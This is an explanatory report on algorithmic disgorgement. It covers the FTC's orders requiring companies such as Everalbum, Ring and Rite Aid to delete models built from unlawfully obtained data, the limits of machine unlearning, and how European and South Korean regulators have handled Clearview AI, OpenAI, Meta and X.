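# Algorithmic disgorgement: orders to delete AI models, and whether compliance can be verified

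## What a model deletion order is and what it has to reach

Algorithmic disgorgement, also called model deletion or algorithmic destruction, is a legal remedy that makes a company destroy unlawfully obtained or misused data and the machine learning models it built with that data. According to law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, first used the remedy in 2019. It used it against Cambridge Analytica, which it accused of harvesting Facebook users' personal information under false pretences.

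Regulators could already fine a company, make it delete the data, and require better conduct in future. But deleting a photograph does not delete what a model learned from it. The model works just as well afterwards, so an order that covers only the data lets the company keep using, licensing or selling the product it took the data to build. An order that also covers the model has to define what counts as the model, because a single training project can leave behind many things that might.

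### One photograph, from upload to derived model

The FTC's *Complaint* against Everalbum, a Californian company with a photo storage app called Ever, contains enough detail to trace most of a picture's path. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For example, a user in Ohio might have uploaded a few dozen sharp pictures of her sister in 2017 and tagged them "Jane".

The first thing to delete is the uploaded photo on Ever's servers, but that was soon not the only copy. Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum ran scripts that extracted faces from users' photos, and it combined millions of these with public images to make four training datasets. The scripts skipped faces that were blurry, small or duplicated, and kept only people who appeared in some minimum number of tagged photos. Jane would probably have qualified. Her face would then exist as an upload, as a cropped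 image in one or more datasets, and perhaps in a backup, which Everalbum warned in its privacy policy might outlast a deletion. Erasing the upload would leave the other copies in place. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told customers that deactivating an account would permanently delete their photos, but kept all of those photos until at least October 2019.

The next thing to delete is the face embedding, which Everalbum's help page described as "a string of numbers". An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of typically a few hundred numbers, that face recognition software computes from a picture of a face. The software compares these vectors instead of pixels, because two pictures of the same person produce vectors that are closer together than those of strangers. If the company deletes only the photo, the vector stays in its database and can still match Jane in any new picture the company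 compares with it. But an embedding is still a record about one face, so an engineer can find and erase it if the company kept track of where it came from.

The weights are much harder to deal with. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, and each connection between units carries a number, its weight. Together the weights determine the model's output for a given input. To set them, the training program feeds the network a batch of faces, measures the error (two pictures of Jane too far apart, say, or Jane and a stranger too close), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, averaged over the batch, and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

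Jane's picture enters only through *g*, blended with the other faces in its batch. The shifted weights then change the errors, and so the slopes, that the program computes for every later batch. With a plain average, anyone who knows the mean *m* of *n* numbers can remove one of them, *x*, exactly, because the new mean is (*nm* − *x*)/(*n* − 1). Nobody has a comparable formula for a deep network, because one picture affects every later update. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that a model is not a database, and that there is no clean way to locate one training example in its parameters and delete it.

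So deleting the photo does not change the weights. How much they hold about Jane varies. A good model mostly learns general skills from its training data, but some models can reproduce training examples nearly word for word. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, said in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in an altered form that somebody may still be able to extract.

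A deletion order also has to reach checkpoints. Training runs are long and sometimes crash, so engineers save the weights at intervals. Each saved file is a usable model, though often a slightly worse one, and any checkpoint saved after the first use of Jane's picture is affected by it to some degree. Companies also train several versions of a model. Everalbum tested the technology it had built from its first two datasets and then discarded it, but a company can drop a version from its product without erasing the files. Because whoever holds the weights can largely reproduce the model's capabilities without repeating the training, as Wilf-Townsend points out, one forgotten checkpoint on a backup drive is enough to undo a deletion.

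Copies of a model can also exist outside the company that trained it. Everalbum submitted the version it trained in June 2018 to a US government standards laboratory for accuracy testing. It used the August 2019 version in the Ever app and in services that its business brand, Paravision, offered to other companies for security, access control and payments. By then, it had restricted the training faces to those of users who had turned face recognition on. A customer of such a service has a copy of the weights if it installs the software on its own machines, but not if it sends pictures to the vendor's server and receives only the results. Paravision's customers never received Ever users' photos, according to the FTC, so deleting every photo would not have affected those customers.

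Finally, engineers build derived models from existing ones, either by fine-tuning a model, which means continuing its training on new data, or by training a new model on an existing model's outputs. A building-security firm might fine-tune a face recognition model on pictures of its own staff. Jane's face appears nowhere in the new data, but it helped set the weights that the fine-tuning started from. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at the firm Debevoise & Plimpton, warned companies that an order may therefore require deleting several models in a chain. The FTC calls what must be deleted "affected work product", which in the Everalbum case covered models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the biometric data of Ever users. That wording seems to cover a fine-tuned model, but it is less clear whether it covers a model trained only on another model's outputs.

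### How disgorgement came to apply to models

Ordinary monetary disgorgement is a court order that makes a wrongdoer give up the profit from the wrong. Courts measure it by the wrongdoer's gain, not the victim's loss, and limit it to net profits, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

FTC officials extended the idea from money to software. When the agency fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine let Google keep a predictive algorithm that ill-gotten data had made more valuable. In 2021, Chopra praised the Everalbum settlement for making the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The same year, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and two co-authors set out a general rule that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the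 data or from any algorithm it develops with them.

Model deletion only loosely resembles monetary disgorgement. Monetary disgorgement takes only the gain that the wrong caused, whereas the FTC's wording covers any model that the unlawful data helped build, however little the data contributed. Wilf-Townsend therefore doubts that disgorgement doctrine supports the remedy as the FTC has framed it. Unlike disgorged money, a deleted model also can't be given to the victims.

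The FTC also had a practical reason to value the remedy. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of getting money from companies through the courts. The FTC could still seek non-monetary orders, and Gesser and colleagues counted model destruction among the strongest.

### The legal powers behind an order

No American statute mentions model deletion. The FTC usually starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Both counts against Everalbum were for deception,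 one over its statements to users about switching face recognition off and the other over its statements about deleting their photos.

When the FTC has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may contest the charges before an administrative law judge or settle by accepting a consent order, which is a binding order with negotiated terms. A company that settles usually doesn't admit the allegations, but it gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC publishes the proposed terms for comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make them final. Once the order is final, each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty, as Everalbum acknowledged when it signed the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*.

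A company that agrees in a settlement to delete its model does not go to court to challenge the FTC's power to order the deletion, and Wilf-Townsend, writing in 2025, knew of no court that had ruled on the remedy.

In Europe, national supervisory authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 58 (GDPR.eu, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*) lets them order a company to bring its processing into line with the law, limit or ban the processing, and order the erasure of personal data. The article does not list models, but the EDPB addressed them in a 2024 opinion requested by the Irish authority. In the EDPB's view, an authority may order a company to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. Where that is not possible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, if the measure is proportionate. Relevant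 factors include the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. The authority may also consider how the company could fix the problem itself, such as by retraining.

The same opinion says that a company deploying another developer's model should make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it by processing personal data unlawfully. The company cannot ignore a regulator's or court's finding that the developer did. If a company can show that a model is anonymous, so that nobody could realistically get personal data out of it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation and the original breach should not affect it. This differs from the FTC's wording, which depends on the data used to build a model rather than the data that remains in it.

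### Deletion, influence and proof

An alternative to destroying a model or leaving it alone is machine unlearning, a branch of research that tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model so that the data have no influence on the result. Approximate unlearning changes the trained model to resemble one that never had the data, without fully retraining it.

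Once unlearning is possible, the question of whether a company complied becomes three separate questions: whether it deleted the model, whether it removed the data's influence, and whether an outsider can tell.

The answers can differ within a single case. If a company wipes its servers but keeps a checkpoint, it has not deleted the model, although no user of the app would notice. If it destroys every copy of the original but keeps a fine-tuned descendant, Jane's pictures still influence the model it kept. If it retrains from scratch without her pictures, it removes their influence but still has a face recognition model to sell. The new model may also recognise Jane, because engineers build these systems to handle faces that were never in the training data. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's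 training data and still end up with a model that can produce something very like Spiderman.

Conversely, a filter can block every answer about Jane while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression, and they object to researchers and policymakers treating it as interchangeable with removal. A regulator can therefore learn little about whether Jane's picture still influences a model by questioning the service, since the model may recognise her without ever having trained on her, or a filter may be hiding the picture's influence.

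There are roughly three views of the remedy. Supporters of whole-model deletion, which means destroying every copy of the trained model, argue that anything less lets a company keep what it gained by breaking the law and gives other companies little reason to obey it. Critics such as Wilf-Townsend accept deletion in some cases but want courts and agencies to first weigh the company's culpability, the harm to everyone affected and the narrower alternatives, because otherwise a company can lose a valuable model over a small amount of unlawful data. Advocates of unlearning would have the company remove the data's influence and keep the model.

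## What the FTC ordered, from Cambridge Analytica to OkCupid

Between 2019 and 2024, the FTC obtained at least eight orders that made companies destroy models or algorithms. Other counts are possible, because some orders mention models without requiring a company to delete one. This count includes only orders to delete models, algorithms or similar products already built from the data at issue, and it treats separate orders against people who took part in the same scheme as one. It excludes orders that cover only data or only stop a company from building new models with the data.

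| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete, besides data | Deadline and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collected Facebook users' identities after promising not to | Algorithms or equations that came even partly from the data | 10 days; longer for material held by an agency or under a legal duty |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Models built even partly with Ever users' biometric data | 90 days; legal duties to keep evidence |
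| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without parents' permission | Models built even partly with children's data from the Kurbo app | 90 days |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected pupils' data without valid consent | Models built even partly with that data | 90 days; legal duties to keep evidence |
| Ring, 2023 | Unlawfully reviewed customers' home videos | Models that Ring could reasonably identify as built from staff annotation of older videos | 90 days, unless deletion was "technically infeasible" |
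| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Models derived from the shoppers' images | 60 days to tell third parties to delete |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Sold precise location data without adequate safeguards | Products built from location data collected without consent | Consent, de-identification, or making the data non-sensitive |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data without adequate notice or consent | Products or algorithms that its subsidiary Jumpshot derived from the data | None in the FTC's summary |

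No company on this list fought the remedy. Seven settled, and Cambridge Analytica never responded to the complaint. Four of the settlements (WW, Edmodo, Ring and Rite Aid) went to federal court, but both sides had already signed them, so they did not test the FTC's power to impose the remedy.

### An order against a bankrupt company

Cambridge Analytica offered voter profiling to political campaigns. In *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's November 2019 ruling, Commissioner Noah Phillips described how the company built its profiles. It had learned of University of Cambridge research that found the Facebook pages people "liked" could predict their personalities. For example, liking pages about George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* was associated with a conservative and conventional personality.

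Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the university, turned this kind of research into a commercial project. Participants received a few dollars to answer survey questions and let Kogan's app read their Facebook profiles. Kogan trained an algorithm on their answers and likes until it could predict personality from likes alone. He could then score participants' friends who hadn't taken the survey, because Facebook also let the app read their profiles. The app collected data on 50 to 65 million friends through 250,000 to 270,000 participants.

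Anyone who kept the algorithm could therefore have gone on scoring new people even after deleting the profiles.

The FTC's main charge was that the project broke a promise to participants. After half of them at first refused the app access to their profiles, the project added an assurance that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". It then downloaded their Facebook User IDs, which connect directly to their profiles.

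The FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any work product that originated from it in whole or in part, "including any algorithms or equations". The company had to do this within ten days of the order taking effect, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement within thirty days. It also had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything that came from it. If a government agency had the material, the ten days began when the agency returned it. The order mentioned the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, as a possible holder.

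By then, hardly any of Cambridge Analytica was left to carry out these instructions. It had filed for liquidation in May 2018, fourteen months before the FTC's complaint. It missed the deadline to answer, so the FTC's rules allowed the commissioners to treat the allegations as fact. The bankruptcy trustee did not object and asked only for small changes, mostly about access to company records.

Kogan's company had also kept the original dataset. It licensed the scores to an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, and in 2015 it handed over the data it had used to train the algorithm. Kogan and the affiliate later certified to Facebook that they had deleted everything, but Phillips found that other people or entities still had data from the app. In July 2019 the FTC had reached separate settlements with Kogan and with Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, that required both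 men to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. These settlements probably mattered more than the order against Cambridge Analytica, since Kogan had trained the algorithm.

The case is the only one of the eight that ended in a reasoned ruling, but the ruling contains little explanation of why an algorithm should be deleted along with the data. Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC write an order broadly enough to prevent similar violations in future. He described the deletion paragraph in only one sentence.

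### "In whole or in part"

Everalbum was still in business and had a face recognition product to lose, so the FTC had to define more carefully what the company must delete. The order covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" collected from users of the Ever app. Biometric information includes any image of an identifiable person's face.

The order sets no minimum for "in part." If Everalbum had trained a model on ten million public pictures and one photo of Jane, the model would be affected work product, and the company would have to destroy it. This would be true even if the company could show that a model trained without Jane's photo would have worked equally well.

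The word "developed" may cover more models than "trained" would. Engineers usually hold back some photos from training and use them to compare versions of a model. These photos never change the model's weights, but they help determine which version the company keeps, so the FTC could reasonably argue that the company developed the model using them.

The definition also covers biometric information from all Ever users, not just photos that Everalbum had used deceptively. It includes users who had chosen to turn face recognition on, so even the version from August 2019 falls within the wording.

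The order would not have covered a model that Everalbum had built entirely from public images, without any Ever photos. It also left Everalbum with most of what it needed to build a replacement. The company had thirty days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts, but it could keep everyone else's. It could train a new model on those photos if it first told users how it would use them, separately from its privacy policy, and got their express consent.

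Everalbum had ninety days to delete its face embeddings, but it could keep the embedding of any user who consented within that time. It also had ninety days to delete the models, and it could not keep them even if users later consented. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists these duties without explaining the difference. A likely reason is that an embedding describes one person, who can agree to its use, while a model combines data from many people, all of whom would have to agree.

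Everalbum could keep the models only if a government agency's request or another legal obligation, such as a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, required it to. It then had to describe what it was keeping and name the obligation. Once the obligation ended, it had thirty days to confirm to the FTC under oath that it had deleted the material.

The order bound Everalbum, its successors, its staff, and anyone working in concert with it who had notice of the order. It did not require them to ask the businesses that had bought Paravision's face recognition services to delete their copies. Paravision later filed a compliance report with the FTC.

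### The same definition in two children's cases

The FTC next used the definition against companies that had collected data from children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services for children to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It also lets the government seek a fine for a first violation, so the FTC could combine model deletion with a fine.

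Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) marketed to children as young as eight, recorded their food intake, activity and weight. According to the FTC, the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim to be over 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates in the app to show that they were younger, but kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies. WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million, and a federal court approved the order in March 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* noted that the agency had not previously used the remedy in a COPPA case.

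The law firm Wiley quoted the definition of affected work product in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). It matched Everalbum's, except that the data was children's personal information from the Kurbo app. WW and Kurbo had ninety days to destroy the affected models and confirm this under oath. As with Everalbum's face embeddings, they could keep a child's data if a parent consented afterwards, but the definition had no such exception for models.

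The FTC alleged that Edmodo, which ran an online platform for schools, collected pupils' data without valid parental consent, kept the data too long, and unfairly left teachers and schools to meet the company's legal duties without enough information. The proposed order that accompanied the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) gave Edmodo sixty days to destroy the data from any account for which it had not obtained consent by then, and ninety days to destroy the affected models.

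In the Edmodo order, the FTC limited affected work product to models built with children's data that the company had collected "without Verifiable Parental Consent or School Authorization". Edmodo could therefore keep a model built solely from properly authorised data, whereas the Everalbum and Kurbo definitions had no such condition. The new wording leaves unclear whether Edmodo could keep a model if parents consented after it was trained. The order defines parental consent as permission given before the company collects the data. On a literal reading, a parent who agreed in the summer of 2023 could let Edmodo keep the child's records, but not a model it had trained on them the year before. But the order uses the same term for the consent that Edmodo could still seek after the settlement, so the company would have had an argument for keeping the model.

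The order also did not cover services that Edmodo provided to foreign governments, so the company could have kept any model it had trained solely on pupils' data from those services.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced that the government had suspended Edmodo's $6 million penalty because the company showed it could not pay. Edmodo's duty to delete did not depend on its finances.

### What Ring could keep, and why the Alexa order doesn't count

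Ring makes home security cameras and has belonged to Amazon since February 2018. The FTC's case concerned customers' recordings that employees or contractors had watched for research and development. In such work, someone typically watches a clip and labels what it shows, such as a person or a car, and engineers then train a model to produce the same labels.

The definition in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) begins with the familiar "in whole or in part" but is narrower in three ways. It covers only models developed from the review and annotation of recordings, only recordings from before March 2018, and only models "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant" as having been developed that way.

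Because of the last condition, which models Ring had to delete could depend on its records. If Ring had kept a list of the clips used to train each model, it could identify every affected model and would have to delete them all. If its engineers had copied labelled clips between projects for years without recording it, some affected models might no longer be reasonably identifiable, and Ring could keep those. Everalbum's order had no such condition, so Everalbum would have broken it by missing a model, even one that was hard to trace.

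The Ring order also had an exception that the Everalbum and Edmodo orders lacked. Ring had ninety days to delete the affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". To use this exception, its chief executive had to identify the models, certify under oath that deleting them was infeasible, and give a reasonable explanation. The executive could rely on personal knowledge or on the company's experts.

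The order does not define "technically infeasible". Deleting a file of model weights is easy, so the exception may have been meant for harder cases, such as a model already installed on cameras in customers' homes or merged into other software. The deletion section does not require Ring to get the FTC's approval for a claim of infeasibility, or to stop using a model it says it cannot delete. The order therefore gave Ring considerably more discretion than Everalbum had.

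The order over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, came the same year. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's personal information longer than it needed and failed to delete data when parents or other users asked. The FTC says Amazon agreed to pay $25 million.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) barred Amazon from using deleted information to create or improve any "Data Product", but did not require it to delete existing ones. The order defines a Data Product as any model, derived data or other tool developed using Alexa users' voice recordings, their locations or children's information. It also states that the ban does not limit Amazon's use of any product it had created before it processed the deletion.

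Suppose Amazon had trained a speech model on a child's recordings in 2020 and deleted the recordings in 2023 at a parent's request. It could not use those recordings again, but it could keep the 2020 model and continue selling devices that used it. The Alexa order therefore does not meet the counting rule. It also shows that the FTC did not always demand model deletion when a company had trained models on data it should have deleted.

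### Rite Aid and the vendors' software

In the cases described so far, the FTC objected mainly to how a company had obtained or kept data, or to who had looked at it. Its complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was instead about how the company used a face recognition system.

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. It and two outside companies built a database of suspects with tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. Employees acted on these matches by following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave or calling the police.

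The FTC called Rite Aid's use of facial recognition unfair because the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. Covington's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) lists alleged failures that include not testing the system's accuracy, not enforcing image quality standards and not training employees adequately. Customers would have suffered the same false accusations even if Rite Aid had collected every image with permission.

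Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos and, as summarised in Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition*, any data, models or algorithms derived from them. The word "derived" limits what had to be deleted, because a face recognition vendor normally trains its model before a shop uses it. When Rite Aid added a suspect's picture to the database, the software would have computed an embedding from it and compared that with the embeddings of faces on the store's cameras. Rite Aid had to delete the embedding because it came from Rite Aid's picture. The vendor's model was not derived from Rite Aid's pictures unless the vendor had also used them to train or improve it.

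That possibility explains why the order reached beyond Rite Aid. According to The HIPAA Journal, the company had sixty days to identify the third parties that had received its photos or videos and tell them to delete the material. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies Deploying Facial Recognition Continue to Be Watched* notes that the instruction also had to cover models the third parties had developed with the images. The published summaries do not describe a duty for Rite Aid to make sure that vendors obeyed, and the complaint was against Rite Aid rather than its vendors.

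The FTC kept face recognition out of Rite Aid's stores through a five-year ban, not through deletion. The ban covered any such system, including one trained entirely on other people's faces. Without it, Rite Aid could have deleted its database and started a new one with the same software. The ban addressed the alleged wrong directly, while the deletion mostly stopped anyone from reusing the pictures of people whom the system might have wrongly accused.

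### Keeping a product by fixing the data

X-Mode Social, now called Outlogic, sold location data from mobile phones. The FTC charged that until May 2023 the company failed to remove sensitive places from this data, so a buyer could see, for instance, which phones had visited a medical clinic or a domestic violence shelter.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines what X-Mode might have to delete more broadly, in some ways, than Everalbum's order did. A "Data Product" is any model, algorithm or derived data that X-Mode developed in whole or part using location data it had collected without consumers' express consent. This includes predictions and audience segments, which are lists of people grouped for advertisers. But the definition covers only products in the company's custody or control, so it would exclude a list already given to a customer unless X-Mode still controlled it.

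X-Mode also had more ways to avoid deletion. In the FTC's summary, the company had to destroy the location data and any products made from it unless it obtained consumers' consent, de-identified the data or made it non-sensitive. To de-identify the data, X-Mode would need safeguards against anyone linking it back to a person, rules to stop its customers from trying, and procedures to prevent accidental release, and it could not attempt re-identification itself. Under the order, a record that shows only a phone's zip code does not count as location data.

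These options make sense for an audience segment, because the company can remove the identifiers from a list or delete everyone on it because of a hospital visit. They make less sense for a trained model. If X-Mode trained a model on precise, identifiable movements and removed the identifiers from the dataset a year later, the model's weights would not change. Going by the FTC's summary, the company might still be allowed to keep the model.

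Of the orders in the table, X-Mode's most clearly allowed the company to keep a finished product by obtaining consent or cleaning up the data. WW, Edmodo and Everalbum could keep data or embeddings if they later obtained consent, but their orders did not expressly allow them to keep a model that already fell within the definition on that basis.

The antivirus company Avast told customers that its products would protect their privacy by blocking tracking. According to the FTC, it meanwhile collected their browsing histories, stored them indefinitely and sold them through its subsidiary Jumpshot to more than 100 third parties. The buyers received the data in a form that could be linked back to individuals, according to the FTC's analysis in the Federal Register (2024).

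The FTC ordered Avast to delete the browsing data it had transferred to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms that Jumpshot had derived from that data. But more than 100 buyers had also received the data, and any of them could have trained a model that Avast had no means of deleting.

The FTC's 2024 settlement with Cerebral, an online mental health company, is a borderline case. The agency accused Cerebral of sharing patients' sensitive information with other companies for advertising. According to the FTC's announcement, Cerebral had to delete most data it did not use for treatment, payment or running its health services, unless patients agreed to let it keep the data. The announcement did not mention models or algorithms, so on that description the order covers only data and does not count as algorithmic disgorgement.

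### Rytr, OkCupid and the change of course

In 2025 the FTC began to reverse some of its earlier AI enforcement, most clearly in the case of Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the agency had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to write fake reviews, and the resulting order barred it from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

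The order required Rytr to stop offering a feature, but not to destroy a model or any training data. The reversal is still relevant because the FTC could use the same procedure on some of the orders in the table. Everalbum agreed in its settlement that the FTC could alter or set aside the order in the same way as any other Commission order. The Commission also issued the orders against X-Mode and Avast, but a court entered the one against Edmodo and kept the power to modify it.

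Setting aside an old order would end the company's remaining duties, but it would not bring back a model the company had already destroyed. Everalbum's duties last for twenty years and include getting consent before training face recognition on users' photos.

In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid and its owner, Match Group. The agency alleged that OkCupid had broken a promise in its privacy policy by sharing users' photos and other personal information with Clarifai, an outside company that develops image recognition software. The settlement prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, though Clarifai later certified a deletion.

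The facts resemble Everalbum's: in both cases, people uploaded photos to an app for their own purposes, and the FTC alleged that the company misled them about what it did with their data. The main difference is that Everalbum trained the models itself, while OkCupid gave the photos to Clarifai. An order against OkCupid could not have made Clarifai delete a model unless it also bound Clarifai. But the FTC had already dealt with a similar problem in the Rite Aid case by making the company tell third parties to delete what they had built. The FTC could have asked OkCupid to send Clarifai the same instruction.

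One settlement is weak evidence of a general policy, and the FTC has not renounced model deletion. But it does not appear to have announced any new model deletion order between July and early December 2026.

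## What European and South Korean regulators ordered

No European supervisory authority appears to have ordered a company to destroy a trained model. European regulators have made companies delete data, stop collecting it, suspend a service or pay fines, and have persuaded others to change their training plans. In January 2025, South Korea's regulator ordered the payments company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers on their ability to pay.

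People who follow European regulators closely have not reported an order to delete an AI model, but it is hard to be certain that none exists. Every EU country has at least one supervisory authority, Germany has more than a dozen, and they don't publish every decision. In IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* (2025), the lawyer Kyoungsic Min wrote that European authorities had "so far focused on underlying data". According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), by March 2026 Europe had produced only one final decision about the period when companies launched generative AI to the public. That decision fined OpenAI but did not affect its models.

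| Regulator, company and year | What the company had to do | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Clearview AI, 2022 | Stop collecting data on people in Italy and delete what it had | €20 million |
| UK, Clearview AI, 2022 | Stop collecting data on UK residents and delete what it had | £7.5 million |
| France, Clearview AI, 2022 | Stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it had | €20 million |
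| Netherlands, Clearview AI, 2024 | Stop the violations | €30.5 million |
| Italy, OpenAI, 2023–2024 | Stop processing Italian users' data for a time; later, run a publicity campaign | €15 million, annulled in 2026 |
| Ireland, Meta, 2024 | Pause a plan to train on public posts (by agreement) | None |
| Ireland, X, 2024 | Stop training Grok on EU users' public posts (by agreement) | None |
| South Korea, Alipay, 2025 | Destroy a scoring model | None for Alipay |

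### Clearview's database and Clearview's network

Clearview AI is an American company that copies pictures of faces from public websites and sells a search service, mainly to police. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger. Clearview's software turns the face into an embedding, finds the closest embeddings in a database built from billions of pictures, and returns the matching pictures with links to their sources. The product consists of the database and the neural network that computes the embeddings.

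The European orders dealt with Clearview's database, and none required the company to destroy the network. Italy's authority, known as the Garante, told Clearview to erase the data of people in Italy, including biometric data, which covers both the photos and the embeddings. The French and UK regulators made similar demands for people in their own countries. France gave Clearview two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. In 2023 it charged the company a further €5.2 million for failing to show that it had complied. Hamburg's authority had moved in 2021 to make Clearview delete the string of numbers that represented one complainant's face.

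Deleting the embeddings might well have been enough for the people who complained. They objected to being searchable, and a face with no entry in the database cannot come up in a search. An order from Paris to destroy the network would also have shut down searches by police in Texas. A company can, at least in principle, remove one country's residents from a database and keep serving customers elsewhere, but it can't remove them from a network in the same way.

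Even the narrower orders were disputed on territorial grounds. A UK tribunal overturned the British fine and deletion order against Clearview in October 2023. Clearview's customers were by then foreign law enforcement bodies and their contractors, and the tribunal considered their activities outside the reach of UK data protection law. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back.

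### OpenAI and the Garante

The Garante came closest to acting against a large language model. On 30 March 2023, after news reports of a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April on condition that the company make several changes, and the Cross-Border Data Forum says the episode led to a new privacy notice, a way for people to opt out of training, and age checks. The ban covered data processing, and OpenAI kept running the same models in other countries.

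The final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), dealt directly with training. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases, such as consent or its own "legitimate interests", before it processes personal data, and it must be able to prove that it chose one in time. OpenAI told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interests to train its models. But it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and completed the first draft of its assessment of those interests on 24 February 2023, almost three months later. The Garante concluded that OpenAI could not show that it had identified any legal basis before it started processing the data.

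The FTC had ordered model deletion in roughly this situation, where a company had trained a commercial model on personal data and could not prove it had a legal basis for doing so. The Garante responded with a €15 million fine and an order to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

In March 2026 the court in Rome that heard OpenAI's challenge annulled the fine because the wrong country's regulator had imposed it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main base in the EU answers to the authority of the country where it has that base for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. The Irish authority then recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had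 opened formal proceedings.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. It treated the lack of a legal basis as a violation completed on the day ChatGPT launched, and sent the continuing issues to Ireland. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that pending cases move to the new lead authority. The Garante had pointed out that the opinion was about continuing violations. The court replied that the EDPB had written that the question arose "mainly" with those, which did not exclude others. It added that a case stays pending until the authority issues its final decision.

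*Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, calls the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns that it opens a gap in enforcement for the period when companies launched their models. A company could release a model across Europe, wait for a regulator to investigate, and then set up an office in another EU country to move the case there. The court's decision on jurisdiction leaves open whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. The Garante had passed part of that question to Ireland, namely whether legitimate interests can justify training on the data of users and non-users. Any future order about the models themselves would therefore most likely have to come from there.

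### Ireland's agreements with Meta and X

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead authority. In 2024 the DPC twice got companies to stop training on Europeans' posts, both times by agreement.

In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. By the time it began training in May 2025, it had added clearer notices, an easier way to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output.

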